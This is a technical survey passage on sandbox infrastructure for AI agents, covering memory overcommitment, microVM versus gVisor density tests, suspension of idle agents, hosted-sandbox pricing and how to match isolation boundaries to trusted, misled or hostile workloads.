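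DeepSeek overcommits memory heavily. In Huang and colleagues' example request, a container may use up to 4 GB. If all 3,200 containers had that limit, they could together claim 12.8 TB, about eight times the machine's memory.

DeepSeek uses containers mainly for software engineering, and microVMs for work such as security exercises and operating a computer through its screen. The containers also run inside larger virtual machines, so many of them share one guest kernel. Because of these differences, a microVM doesn't necessarily use four times as much memory as a container would for the same work.

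At 3,200 containers per machine, processor time becomes scarce too. Each machine has about 190 cores, so a container can use no more than 6% of a core on average. Running 3,200 of the agents that Zheng and colleagues measured would have taken 240 to 420 cores. DeepSeek's containers must have been idle more of the time, unless its cores are much faster. When the company's own machines pass 80% utilization, the platform sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines.

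### Google's test of microVMs and gVisor

In July 2026, Google published a test that put both boundaries on the same machine. Williams and Linde (2026), in *Do more with less*, describe adding agents based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, until health checks began to fail regularly. The machine was an n2-standard-48, which has 48 virtual processors and 192 GB of memory:

| Setup | Agents | Machine's memory divided by agents |
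|---|---|---|
| Kata microVMs | 61 | 3.1 GB |
| gVisor | 88 | 2.2 GB |
| gVisor, with warm pools for sudden demand | 133 | 1.4 GB |
| gVisor, with heavier use of suspension | 274 | 0.7 GB |

Plain gVisor ran 88 agents per machine and the microVMs ran 61, so changing the boundary gave a gain of 44%. The two higher figures depend mainly on suspending idle agents, which Google didn't try with the microVMs. Williams and Linde describe 274 agents per machine as more than three times the baseline. It is 4.5 times the microVM figure and 3.1 times the plain gVisor figure.

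Google has an interest in the result because it created gVisor and sells the product that uses it here. The setup also put the Kata microVMs at a disadvantage. The n2-standard-48 is a virtual machine on Google's cloud, so the microVMs almost certainly relied on nested virtualization, which is slower and which gVisor doesn't need.

The difference of nearly 1 GB per agent is also much more than a small guest kernel should need. Fixed memory sizes for the microVMs or the overhead of nested virtualization could explain part of it, but Google does not state how much memory each microVM had or which resource ran out first. The test helps customers choose between these two options on Google's cloud, but it is weaker evidence of how gVisor and microVMs compare on a physical server.

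Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project behind Google's product, ran a similar test on a smaller Google machine with 30 GB of memory. Every sandbox contained a Chrome browser for an agent to use. The test also tried swap, in which the kernel moves idle memory to a disk:

| Boundary | Reliable number without swap | With swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 120 | 200 |
| gVisor | 80 | 160 |
| Kata with the Cloud Hypervisor monitor | – | 50 |
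| Kata with QEMU | – | 20 |

The figure for ordinary containers fits the simple model. The machine had about 28 GB for sandboxes, and each browser used 200 to 250 MB, so 115 to 140 sandboxes should fit. If memory was also the limit with gVisor, its figure of 80 sandboxes would mean that each one used about 120 MB of extra memory.

Kata fits 2.5 times as many sandboxes on a machine with the Cloud Hypervisor monitor as with QEMU, which emulates far more devices. Agent Sandbox describes these microVMs as nested, so they had the same disadvantage as in Google's test.

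Starting more browsers at once slowed startup, but swap by itself did not. With 120 containers, the slowest 1% took about a minute to have Chrome ready, with or without swap. With 200 containers, which worked reliably only with swap, the slowest 1% took almost four and a half minutes. On a larger machine with 120 GB of memory, where one container started each second, 768 containers took an average of only 6 seconds each to start. The project had to reserve processor cores for system services, because otherwise starting containers could crash the machine.

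### Two copies of every file

A microVM can waste memory in two ways that an ordinary container avoids. First, when a guest program reads a file from a virtual disk, the host and the guest's kernel each keep a copy of the data in memory. If 500 guests read the same Python library, the host's memory may contain 501 copies of it. Second, when guest programs free memory, the host isn't notified, so it keeps that memory allocated to the guest.

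DeepSeek removes the duplicate copies by presenting read-only files to the guest as memory instead of a disk. When a guest program reads such a file, the processor's address translation leads directly to the host's copy, which all guests on the machine share. This increases *s* in the model. Huang and colleagues found that sharing the files this way reduced peak memory use by 40.2% in a test with real training tasks. If memory were the only limit, the same machine could hold about 1.7 times as many microVMs.

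The method raised peak processor use from 26.5% to 41.4%, perhaps because the first access to each part of a file can make a program wait. The guest's kernel also needs a 64-byte record for every 4,096 bytes of the device, so a 128 GB device takes 2 GB of the guest's memory before anyone uses it. DeepSeek therefore shares only the base system and tools this way, and uses ordinary virtual disks for files that agents change.

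Sharing one copy also brings back the risk of timing leaks between sandboxes that use the same image. This matters little for DeepSeek's own agents, but an operator with several customers could limit this risk by sharing files only among microVMs that belong to the same customer.

To recover free memory, DeepSeek has the guest's kernel report unused blocks, which the host then takes back. By default, the kernel reports only whole 2 MB blocks. A second Linux feature, DAMON, helps free blocks of that size by discarding the guest's copy of file data that no program has used for some time. Peak memory use hardly changed, but total use over the test fell by 21.2%. Using both methods gave the lowest memory use.

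### Telling the host when a tool has finished

Free-page reporting works slowly and doesn't reclaim the memory of a harness that is waiting for the model. The host could shrink the guest's memory during the wait, but the next tool might then run out of memory and stall or fail. If the host instead swaps out pages that no program has used recently, it may write data left over from a finished tool to disk, even though no program will read that data again.

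Wu and colleagues point out that the harness has the missing information, because it starts each tool and receives its result. Their system, Tide, puts the harness in one region of the guest's memory and each tool in its own region. The regions consist of whole 2 MB blocks, the size that hosts often use to speed up address translation. In an ordinary guest, one block can contain memory from both the harness and a finished tool, so the host can't take back the tool's memory without splitting the block and slowing the harness.

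A small helper program named Anchor sits between the harness and everything outside it. When the harness requests a test run, Anchor creates a new region and starts the tests there. When the last test process exits, Anchor has the guest's kernel report the region's blocks, and the host discards them. The harness still gets the test output because Anchor stores it elsewhere.

While the harness waits for a long reply from the model, Anchor can pause it and have the host move its memory to disk. Anchor requests the memory back when the model finishes reasoning and begins its answer, so the memory should be ready before the harness needs it. The guest's memory size never shrinks, so the next tool can use as much memory as before.

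Wu and colleagues tested Tide with recordings of three coding agents. Compared with Firecracker using free-page reporting, it reduced the memory that the host provided for the agents' work:

| Agent | Reduction in memory | Increase in harness time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3% | 5.1% |
| OpenClaude | 41.0% | 1.1% |
| Codex | 34.2% | 1.9% |

These percentages exclude the memory each microVM already held at the start, such as its kernel's, so the saving for a whole microVM would be smaller. The test covered only six tasks, with one recording each. Tide is harder to adopt than DeepSeek's approach, which uses standard Linux features, because Tide needs changes to the guest's kernel and to Firecracker, and the harness has to send its requests through Anchor.

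### Suspending agents that are waiting for people

An agent usually waits seconds or minutes for a model, but a user may leave a session open for hours between prompts. Williams and Nardini (2026), in *Agents are sessions, not requests*, cite a study of GitHub Copilot by Banruo Liu and colleagues in which a typical session with several prompts spent about 80% of its time waiting for the user. Each prompt led to 396 seconds of work on average.

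If a developer sends two prompts an hour, the agent works for 792 seconds out of 3,600, or 22% of the time. Suppose the operator suspends the session after two idle minutes, saving its state and freeing its place on the machine. The session then needs a place for 792 + 240 = 1,032 seconds of each hour, or 29% of the time. A hundred developers would need about 29 places on average instead of 100.

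The operator needs some spare places above the average. If the developers worked independently, the standard deviation would be about 4.5, and 43 places would nearly always be enough. If they all returned from lunch at the same time, they could need many more. In Agent Substrate, Google's open-source system for this, a request that arrives when every place is taken waits up to five seconds by default and then fails. The system also doesn't suspend idle agents by itself, so the harness or the service in front of it has to request each suspension.

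Google's two configurations show that fitting more agents on a machine can make them slower to start. The machine could run 133 agents with a reserve of warm sandboxes for sudden demand. It could run 274 with a smaller reserve and more suspension, but an agent might take up to five seconds to start. That is a small delay for someone returning after half an hour, but an annoying one if it happens at every tool call.

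Suspension also works with microVMs. When a training job loses its processors to another job, DeepSeek saves the idle microVM it was using as a snapshot and ends the microVM's Firecracker process. It suspends containers by freezing their processes and moving their memory to disk. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reports that Google already runs its Gemini work agent on a new service that suspends idle microVMs. Google's July test would therefore have been fairer if it had used suspension with both boundaries.

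### Removing a sandbox and rebuilding it

TenonAgent (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) deletes an idle sandbox and creates a new one for the agent's next action. It keeps the conversation in a controller outside the sandbox and the agent's files in persistent storage. The paper describes a run in which memory rose to 469 MB during a tool call, then stayed near 150 MB while the agent waited. Deleting the sandbox releases nearly all of that 150 MB.

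Removing idle sandboxes is wasteful on a lightly loaded machine, because rebuilding them takes time. With one agent running, keeping the sandbox was faster. With twenty, the memory used by idle sandboxes slowed all the agents enough to cancel that advantage. TenonAgent therefore keeps idle sandboxes while there is plenty of memory and starts removing them as it runs low. If memory becomes very short, it also stops admitting new actions.

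TenonAgent removes a sandbox only if nothing important exists solely in its running programs. It keeps a sandbox if, for example, the agent has started a database or a shell has unsaved settings. Long coding sessions often have such programs, which limits how much memory the method can save.

TenonAgent also predicts how much memory each action will need and charges it against a shared budget. If *A* is the predicted average, *P* the predicted peak and α the fraction of the budget already in use, the charge is

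(1 − α) × *A* + α × *P*

For an action that uses 200 MB on average and 1,000 MB at its peak, TenonAgent counts 400 MB against its memory budget when a quarter of the budget is in use, and 800 MB when three quarters is in use. The figure is lower when more of the budget is free because there is more room for error. If an action's memory use grows faster than predicted, TenonAgent limits its processor time, which slows further growth but does not free memory the action already holds.

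With TenonAgent, all tasks succeeded in tests on both Docker and Firecracker, even when the agents' memory demands were 8.6 times what the machine could provide. Agents finished up to 5.5 times faster with TenonAgent than without it, mostly because they avoided crashes and repeated work. Zhang and colleagues limited the available memory in these tests, so the advantage should be smaller on a machine with more memory.

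### When overcommitting changes the agent's results

Some hosting services already overcommit. E2B assigns physical memory only when a program first uses it, and Modal lets a sandbox exceed its reserved processor time when the machine has some to spare, according to Li and colleagues. This is risky because many agents may become busy at the same time. Running out of memory can kill programs. Running out of processor time only slows them, but the slowdown can mislead an agent that is measuring speed.

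If an agent times a rewritten sorting function while a neighboring sandbox is compiling a large project, the function may appear slower than before, and the agent may discard a real improvement. Li and colleagues tested this effect with AlgoTune, a set of tasks in which agents try to make programs faster. They scored identical solutions on a machine where each sandbox had its full share of resources, and again on an overcommitted one. Overcommitting changed the scores by an average of 77%, raising some and lowering others. Repeating the test with full resources changed them by only 1%.

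Reserving full resources for every sandbox avoids this but is wasteful. In one test by Li and colleagues, the machine used 23% of its processor time on average and never more than a fifth of its memory. TideSand, the system they propose, controls when each tool call begins. A proxy holds back the model's reply until the machine has enough processor time and memory bandwidth for the tool that the reply requests. The agent can't distinguish this delay from a slow model. Once started, the tool runs at nearly normal speed.

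TideSand moves the memory of waiting agents to disk when more than 90% of the machine's memory is in use, and restores it before delivering the next reply. It also saves the state of a few sandboxes before resource-intensive tool calls, so that it can stop a call and repeat it later if the machine becomes overloaded. It had to stop and repeat fewer than 0.5% of calls. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation did, and the average change in AlgoTune scores fell to 4%.

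A slow machine affects an agent less when it is fixing an ordinary bug, because its tests usually pass or fail regardless of speed, though tests with time limits can fail.

### Neighbors on the same core

Two sandboxes can slow each other down even when each has its own processor thread, because many cores run two threads on the same execution units. Huang and colleagues measured this with an agent that plays chess under a time limit. Each of the agent's steps took 45.2% longer when lower-priority work used half of the machine's capacity.

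DeepSeek first gave the other work the lowest priority, so that it would run only when the chess agent didn't need the thread. This improved the time by 3.4% at most, because the other work could still run on the core's second thread. The company then turned on core scheduling, a Linux feature that controls which programs may share a core. With both measures, the slowdown fell to 17.3%. The remaining slowdown came mainly from lower processor speeds under heavy load and competition for memory bandwidth and the outer cache.

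Core scheduling can also protect against timing leaks, but DeepSeek's configuration groups programs by urgency, so two urgent programs from different users can still share a core. An operator with hostile tenants would have to group programs by tenant instead, which may leave more threads idle.

### Isolates per machine

Cloudflare says that one runtime process can hold hundreds or thousands of isolates, and it runs several such processes on a machine. The model gives a similar range. A process with 8 GB for isolates can hold 1,600 if each uses 5 MB, but only 62 if each uses the full 128 MB that Cloudflare allows. Physical memory will usually run out well before a process reaches the address-space limit of 16,384 isolates.

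When agents run short snippets, a machine can serve far more agents than it has isolates in memory, because an isolate that runs once and is then discarded uses memory only while it exists. Suppose a machine has 64 cores and each snippet uses one core for 50 milliseconds. The machine can run 1,280 snippets a second, but only 64 isolates exist at any moment, and at 5 MB each they need 320 MB. If each agent runs one snippet every ten seconds, the machine can serve 12,800 agents.

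If every snippet also waits a second for a reply from a web service, about 1,340 are in memory at once, and together they need less than 7 GB. Processor time would still limit the number of agents. These estimates leave out the harnesses and assume perfectly even demand, so a real machine would serve fewer agents.

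## Prices and the choice of boundary for three kinds of agent work

Many developers rent sandboxes from a hosted service, and their bill depends as much on what the provider charges for as on the isolation boundary. The boundary affects the bill because one machine can hold far more isolates than virtual machines, which should make isolates cheaper.

### What the services charge for

E2B, which rents Firecracker microVMs, charges for every second a sandbox runs and nothing while it is paused. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* explains that the rate depends on the processors and memory the customer has allocated, even if the agent barely uses them.

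This is poor value for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. Vercel, which also rents microVMs, charges for processor time only while code is using the processor, but charges for allocated memory throughout. Cloudflare has billed for its Linux sandboxes the same way since November 2025. Cloudflare's *New CPU Pricing for Containers and Sandboxes* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that uses 20% of one processor for an hour. The processor charge was 7.2 cents under the old system and would be about 1.4 cents under the new one.

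Modal runs its sandboxes in gVisor. Customers pay for the resources they request or use, whichever is higher, according to Modal's *Sandbox resources and pricing*. Modal charges three times its list price for sandboxes because it doesn't interrupt them to make room for other work, according to *Pricing as magical as our product*. Most of the price is therefore for the promise not to interrupt sandboxes, rather than for gVisor.

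AWS Lambda charges for each invocation and for running time multiplied by memory. It charges extra to isolate a customer's own users from one another. In AWS's example, a company runs its users' code ten million times a month, for two seconds each. The bill is $368.74, of which $33.40 (9%) pays for keeping 1,000 users in separate environments.

Cloudflare charges for each piece of code loaded in its Dynamic Workers, which run in isolates. Cloudflare's *Pricing* for Dynamic Workers counts a new Worker whenever the code or its identifier changes, and on every call to `load()`. Some services also charge for storage while a sandbox is suspended. AWS, for example, charges for Lambda MicroVMs by the second while they run, and then for storing the snapshot.

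These were the main rates in the second half of 2026. A vCPU is a virtual processor, usually one thread of a physical core:

| Service | Boundary | One vCPU for an hour | Memory for an hour | Other charges | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Dynamic Workers | V8 isolate | $0.072, active use | None | $0.002 per Worker per day, $0.30 per million requests | August |
| Modal | gVisor | $0.071, requested or used | $0.024 per GiB | – | December |
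| E2B | MicroVM | $0.050, allocated | $0.016 per GiB | $150 a month for the Pro plan | August |
| Vercel | MicroVM | $0.128, active use | $0.021 per GB | $0.60 per million sandboxes created, $0.08 per GB per month for snapshots | September |
| Cloudflare Containers | Virtual machine | $0.072, active use | $0.009 per GiB | A small charge for disk space | July |

The three bills below leave out monthly plan fees and free allowances.

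### A million one-off snippets

Suppose a model writes a million different snippets in a month, each needing 50 milliseconds of processor time, and the harness runs each one in a new sandbox. With Dynamic Workers, the loading fee is 1,000,000 × $0.002 = $2,000. If starting each isolate takes another 5 milliseconds of processor time, the processor charge is $1.10, and requests add $0.30.

A Linux sandbox also has to start and stop, so suppose each one runs for three seconds:

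| Service | Size of each sandbox | A million snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Dynamic Workers | One isolate | $2,001 |
| Vercel | 1 vCPU, 2 GB | $709 |
| E2B | 2 vCPUs, 0.5 GiB | $91 |
| Modal | 1/8 core, 128 MiB | $17 |
| Cloudflare Containers | 1/4 vCPU, 1 GiB | $9 |

Isolates, the lightest boundary, have by far the highest price. Cloudflare charges the same for processor time in isolates and in virtual machines, so the loading fee accounts for the difference. Cloudflare's container figure excludes the Worker and Durable Object that control each container, but adding them is unlikely to close the gap. Vercel's bill is high because it charges for at least one minute of memory per sandbox, although the snippet needs only a few seconds.

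AWS Lambda functions also run in Firecracker microVMs, but Lambda reuses an environment for later calls from the same user. At the rates in AWS's example, a million snippets would cost about $4 with 1 GB of memory and a new environment for 2% of calls. If every snippet ran in a new environment, the million would still cost less than $200.

Dynamic Workers are much cheaper when the code repeats. A generated automation that runs unchanged a million times in a month, under one identifier, counts as at most 31 Workers and costs about six cents in loading fees. For one-off code, the harness can prompt the model to put several steps in one snippet, so that fewer Workers are loaded. The isolate also starts within milliseconds, which may be worth paying for if a user is waiting.

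Varda and colleagues argue that the fee is typically negligible next to the cost of generating the code. This depends on the model. Suppose each snippet takes 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. At the October 2026 list prices that Li and colleagues collected, the tokens for a million snippets would cost:

| Model | Tokens | Cloudflare's loading fee as a share of the token cost |
|---|---|---|
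| GPT-6 Astra | $35,000 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $7,000 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $350 | 571% |

The argument holds for GPT-6 Astra, but with GPT-6 Luna the sandbox costs almost six times as much as the tokens. Discounts for repeated input would further increase the sandbox's share of the total cost.

### A thousand coding sessions

A coding session needs Linux, so Dynamic Workers can't run it. Suppose each of a thousand sessions lasts 30 minutes and uses 10% of two vCPUs on average:

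| Service | Size of each sandbox | A thousand sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Modal, with resources reserved | 1 core (2 vCPUs), 4 GiB | $119 |
| E2B | 2 vCPUs, 4 GiB | $83 |
| Vercel | 2 vCPUs, 4 GB | $55 |
| Cloudflare Containers | 2 vCPUs, 8 GiB | $45 |
| Modal, with a small request | 1/8 core, 0.5 GiB, with bursts | $23 |

Modal has both the highest and the lowest price, with the same gVisor boundary. The lower price assumes the agent uses a full core and 2 GiB for a tenth of the session and stays within its small resource request for the rest. Modal allows such bursts only when the machine has spare resources, so a large build might slow down or run out of memory. At the higher price, Modal guarantees the full core and 2 GiB.

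Fixed fees can matter more than any of these differences. E2B's Pro plan, which includes custom sandbox sizes, costs $150 a month, nearly twice the usage charge for all 1,000 sessions.

A company with steady demand can also rent machines and run the sandboxes itself. AWS lists a virtual machine with four vCPUs and 16 GB of memory at $0.1632 an hour. If the machine runs three sessions at a time, a thousand sessions take 167 hours and cost $27. This assumes the machine is always full and excludes the cost of the engineers who maintain it. AWS Nitro Sandboxes could give each session its own virtual machine at no extra charge, on machines that support them.

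To compare sandboxes with tokens, Li and colleagues ran three OpenAI models at their highest effort setting on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a collection of command-line tasks. The last column applies their proportions to E2B's $83 bill:

| Model | Processor and memory, share of total cost | Tokens for a thousand sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 16.4% | $423 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.5% | $165 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.2% | $29 |

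The token figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks can be longer and more demanding than ordinary coding sessions, but they suggest that the sandbox is a minor expense with one model and the main expense with another.

The sandbox's share of the cost will probably keep growing, because token prices have fallen sharply while Amazon's container prices have barely changed. Li and colleagues report that among models scoring at least 50% on an earlier version of the benchmark, the lowest price per million tokens fell from $4.50 for those released in November 2025 to $0.111 for those released in July 2026. This slightly overstates the fall, since the November model scored 73.9% and the July model only 50.2%. But GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August, scored 84.3% and cost $0.119.

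### An assistant that is idle most of the day

Suppose a personal assistant handles 20 requests a day, each taking three minutes, and needs about one vCPU and 2 GB of memory. The operator can leave its sandbox running all month or suspend it after one idle minute. With suspension, the sandbox runs for 80 minutes a day, or 40 hours in a 30-day month instead of 720:

| Service | Always running | Suspended or stopped when idle |
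|---|---|---|
| Modal | $86 | $4.80 |
| E2B | $60 | $3.30 |
| Cloudflare Containers | $41 | $2.50 |
| Vercel | $31 | $2.50 |

Cloudflare's figures are for a sandbox with 6 GiB of memory, the smallest size with a full vCPU. Vercel's second figure includes a 5 GB snapshot. Suspension makes each service 12 to 18 times cheaper, whereas the most expensive service in either column costs less than three times as much as the cheapest.

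An assistant that only calls other services may not need Linux. If it runs one new snippet per request in a Dynamic Worker, the loading fee is 600 × $0.002 = $1.20 a month. Its harness can also be a Worker, and Cloudflare doesn't charge Workers for time spent waiting. The isolate is the cheapest option for this assistant, although it is the most expensive for the million snippets. Above about 40 snippets a day, the suspended Linux sandboxes on Vercel or Cloudflare become cheaper.

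If each request uses 10,000 input and 500 output tokens, a month's tokens cost $15 with GPT-6 Sol and $0.75 with GPT-6 Luna. Leaving an E2B sandbox running would cost four times as much as the GPT-6 Sol tokens. Li and colleagues measured agents while they were working, so their cost shares don't apply to an assistant that is idle for 23 hours a day.

The service also has to keep the assistant's work for long enough. Lambda's eight-hour limit on a MicroVM includes time spent suspended, so an assistant that had to be always available would have to save its files elsewhere and start a new MicroVM at least three times a day.

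### DeepSeek's four kinds of sandbox

Some platforms offer several boundaries, so that developers can choose a different one for each task. DeepSeek's DSec has four:

| Sandbox | Typical work | Why it suits the work |
|---|---|---|
| FnCall | Programming exercises, compiling, short GPU programs | No setup for each task and no state to keep |
| Container | Software engineering, general tool use | Ordinary Linux programs at high density |
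| Firecracker microVM | Security exercises, operating a computer | Stronger isolation and a private kernel |
| Full virtual machine | Android, graphics, other complete systems | Features that the other three lack |

FnCall sends code to a container that is already running. For GPU programs, it compiles the code on a CPU first, so the GPU isn't idle during compilation. It can also give a program exclusive use of part of a GPU, which matters when an agent is measuring the program's speed.

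Huang and colleagues provide one Python library for all four, but the researcher's program must specify which kind to use. The platform then searches only for machines that support that kind. This avoids guessing what unfamiliar code will need, although the researcher can still pick the wrong kind.

DSec's categories mostly reflect what the software needs, because all the agents belong to one company. A public service could keep the same four categories, but it would need to stop different customers from sharing FnCall's containers.

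### Cloudflare's two kinds

Cloudflare offers both Dynamic Workers and full Linux sandboxes, which run in virtual machines. Cloudflare's *Sandboxes* recommends a Linux sandbox for code that needs Linux and a Dynamic Worker for code that only calls functions the developer's Worker provides. It recommends Linux sandboxes for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other coding agents. Developers who move to the new version of Cloudflare's sandbox library replace the old code-running feature with a Linux sandbox for Python and a Dynamic Worker for JavaScript.

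Cloudflare considers both Linux sandboxes and Dynamic Workers suitable for untrusted code, so the choice between them doesn't depend on whether the user is hostile. A Linux sandbox starts without internet access, while a Dynamic Worker has access unless the developer turns it off.

Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises giving each user or job a separate sandbox, because code inside one sandbox can reach everything else there. Separate Linux accounts inside a sandbox don't help, since every process keeps root's powers. Cloudflare finds a Linux sandbox by name, so the developer also needs to check who is making each request. Otherwise, a request with another user's sandbox name could open that user's files.

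### Matching the boundary to the work

The first step is to rule out boundaries that can't run the work. The choice among the rest depends on whether the main danger is a trusted user's agent making a mistake, an agent following someone else's instructions, or a tenant trying to break out:

| Work | Boundaries that can run it | Trusted user | Misled agent | Hostile tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off snippets | All for JavaScript; all but isolates for shell commands or compiled Python libraries | Process or isolate | Isolate with no network and few functions | MicroVM or gVisor; isolates with Cloudflare's extra defenses |
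| Coding sessions | All but isolates | Process on a laptop, container on a server | Process if someone is watching, otherwise gVisor or a microVM | MicroVM for each tenant, or gVisor inside one |
| Idle assistant | All if it only calls services; all but isolates if it runs Linux programs | Isolate, or a container that stops when idle | Isolate with few functions, or a suspended gVisor sandbox or microVM | Suspended microVM for each user |

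For snippets from hostile tenants, a hosted microVM costs less than Cloudflare's isolates at these prices. The main reasons to choose the isolate are that it starts faster and offers a simple way to limit what the code can call. If a leak between customers would be disastrous, a microVM is probably worth the extra few hundred milliseconds or more.

For coding sessions that run Docker or kernel monitoring tools, a microVM is a better choice than gVisor. Sessions that run Windows software need a full virtual machine.

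The assistant may be the most exposed to misleading text, because it can spend months reading email and web pages with access to its owner's accounts. The operator should first decide which functions the assistant may call without asking, and then compare boundaries.
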